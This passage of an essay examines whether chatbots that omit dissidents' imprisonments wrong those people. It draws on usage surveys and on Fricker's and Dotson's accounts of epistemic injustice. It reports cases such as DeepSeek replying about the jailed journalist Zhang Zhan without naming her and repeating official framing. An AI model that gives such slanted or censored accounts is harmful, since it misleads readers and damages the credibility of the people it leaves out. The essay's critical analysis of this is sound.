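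Use of AI for information is growing quickly. The US figures come from Pew's August 2026 survey of 5,166 adults, which Plainspoke (2026) summarises. Abu-Fadel (2026) gives the nine-country result in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*.

| Who | What they do | Latest figure | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Get news from AI chatbots at least sometimes | 15% | 9% |
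| US adults | Often see AI summaries in search results | 59% | 45% |
| People in nine countries | Used generative AI for information in the past week | 38% | 24% |
| People worldwide (*Digital News Report*) | Use AI chatbots for news each week | 10% | 7% |

None of these figures measures how much people depend on chatbots. In the Pew survey, 65% of Americans never got news from chatbots, and those who did may also have read newspapers. Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of a week in September 2026, in which about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Questions about foreign dissidents must be a tiny fraction of that. For any one prisoner, though, the relevant number is the share of people looking her up who rely on a chatbot, and losing those readers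 matters most for a prisoner whom few people look up.

A larger difficulty is that the surveys show growing use mostly in countries where people can choose models that answer questions about Chinese dissidents, while the most restrictive chatbots operate in countries the surveys didn't cover. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) surveyed Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China or Russia. The evidence shows that chatbots are widely used and that some have a high rate of failure, but it doesn't show both in the same place.

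American companies that build on Chinese models, as Airbnb and Uber do with Alibaba's Qwen, could expose their users to the models' omissions. But few travellers ask a booking assistant about Gao Yu, and Qwen's billions of downloads don't show how many people read its answers, since one developer can download a model hundreds of times. In Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the head of CTGT, an American AI company, said that financial firms hesitate to use models based on Chinese releases, partly because inherited censorship could skew their output. CTGT sells an alternative, so it benefits from that worry. A greater concern is a Chinese model inside a product that people use for research, such as a school's study assistant or a newsroom's search tool, where readers may not know which company made the model.

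In mainland China the fifth premise could be true of many more readers, because the same regulator oversees all the registered services. But censored search engines and newspapers had already hidden much of what the chatbots leave out, so a chatbot there mostly helps keep people ignorant of facts they already had little chance of learning. Outside China, the argument is most plausible for obscure people whose names appear in only a few reports. It fails for Liu Xiaobo, because a reader with open internet access can find out about his prize and imprisonment in seconds.

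### The wrong to the person left out

A chatbot might wrong a dissident even if most of the public knows her story. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that DeepSeek gave nearly identical replies both times it was asked why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison. Neither reply named her, and both mentioned China's "independent judiciary", the need to respect the law and the dangers of "disinformation". Zhang went to prison for documenting the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, so a reader of these replies would conclude that her reporting there was false.

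In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a hearer believes a speaker less than she deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts that someone needs to understand or explain her own experience. One of Fricker's examples is a woman who suffered sexual harassment before the term existed.

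Zhang's case is close to testimonial injustice, since she is a witness and the reply lowers her credibility. It isn't an exact fit, because a model is not a prejudiced hearer and the hostility it repeats is officials' hostility towards a critic. A reply that leaves out an arrest and otherwise praises the journalist's work fits even less well, as it doesn't address whether she should be believed. Hermeneutical injustice fits neither case well, because nearly everyone has the concept of a political prisoner.

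Kristie Dotson's account of silencing, in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), is more useful here. Dotson starts from the fact that a speaker depends on an audience willing and able to take in what she tells them. An audience can fail her through what Dotson calls pernicious ignorance, a predictable ignorance that harms someone in a particular setting. The audience may not recognise the speaker as someone who knows anything, or the speaker may cut her account short because she sees that her listeners can't follow it.

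Suppose a journalist leaves prison and applies for asylum abroad, and the official handling her case has looked her up with a chatbot that described only her degree and prizes. She now has to persuade someone who believes her career has been untroubled. The chatbot has helped to produce the ignorance that makes her hard to believe, though it has not silenced her by itself. This wrong can occur with only one such official, so it doesn't require the fifth premise.

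Neither philosopher requires intent. Fricker holds that hermeneutical injustice has no perpetrator, and Dotson's definition of epistemic violence explicitly includes unintentional failures. On their view, an omission that a model absorbed from state media by accident could wrong the journalist as much as one that a developer deliberately trained into it. Intent does affect how much blame the developer deserves. A developer that never noticed the gap deserves less blame than one that created it to please a government, and one that has seen the test results and changes nothing falls somewhere between them.

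Under Dotson's two conditions, an omission is an injustice only if the ignorance behind it is predictable and harms someone. The first condition excludes a single mix-up between two people with the same name. A chatbot's failure to mention a small-town football coach seldom meets the second. Nobody has a general right to appear in a chatbot's answers. A journalist has a stronger complaint when the chatbot gives a full account of other prisoners but omits her prison sentence every time.

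### Wikipedia, other chatbots and ordinary selection

Chatbots haven't destroyed the record of a person who still has a Wikipedia article, but the article's existence doesn't show that people know what it says. In September 2014 China blocked particular pages of Chinese Wikipedia, including the one on Liu Xiaobo. Hobbs and Roberts counted about 160,000 more views of the blocked pages on the day of the Instagram block than in the week before, though they couldn't tell which views came from the mainland. The articles already existed, but more people now had the means and an occasion to open them. Wikipedia also doesn't help people it has no article about, and it usually has none about a provincial lawyer with two reports to her name.

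Users can also switch to a different chatbot. This helps with open refusals, and competition probably limits what a company outside China can hide for long, but omissions give the reader no reason to switch. Switching may also help less in Chinese than in English, because American models, too, tend to give more favourable answers about China's leaders in Chinese (84% of the time for GPT-4o, according to Fortune). Someone using a chatbot built into a company's website can't choose the model.

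The hardest objection to answer is that every summary leaves things out. A hundred words on anyone's life will omit most of it, and even a writer with no political purpose has to decide what goes first. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, show that these ordinary choices affect readers' opinions. They asked 1,912 Americans to read short accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia text and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 on related political questions, and readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57.

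The difference is small, and the researchers could no longer detect it when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. But nobody had told GPT-4o to favour a side, and its summaries contained no factual errors. Calling this erasure would make the word too broad to be useful, because it would then apply to every encyclopedia article.

A single omission is never enough to establish erasure. A critic needs to show that the chatbot repeatedly leaves out the same important fact, that it includes comparable facts about comparable people, and that lack of space doesn't explain the omission. For example, lack of space doesn't explain why a biography omits a journalist's prison sentence if it lists her degree, her newspaper and three prizes.
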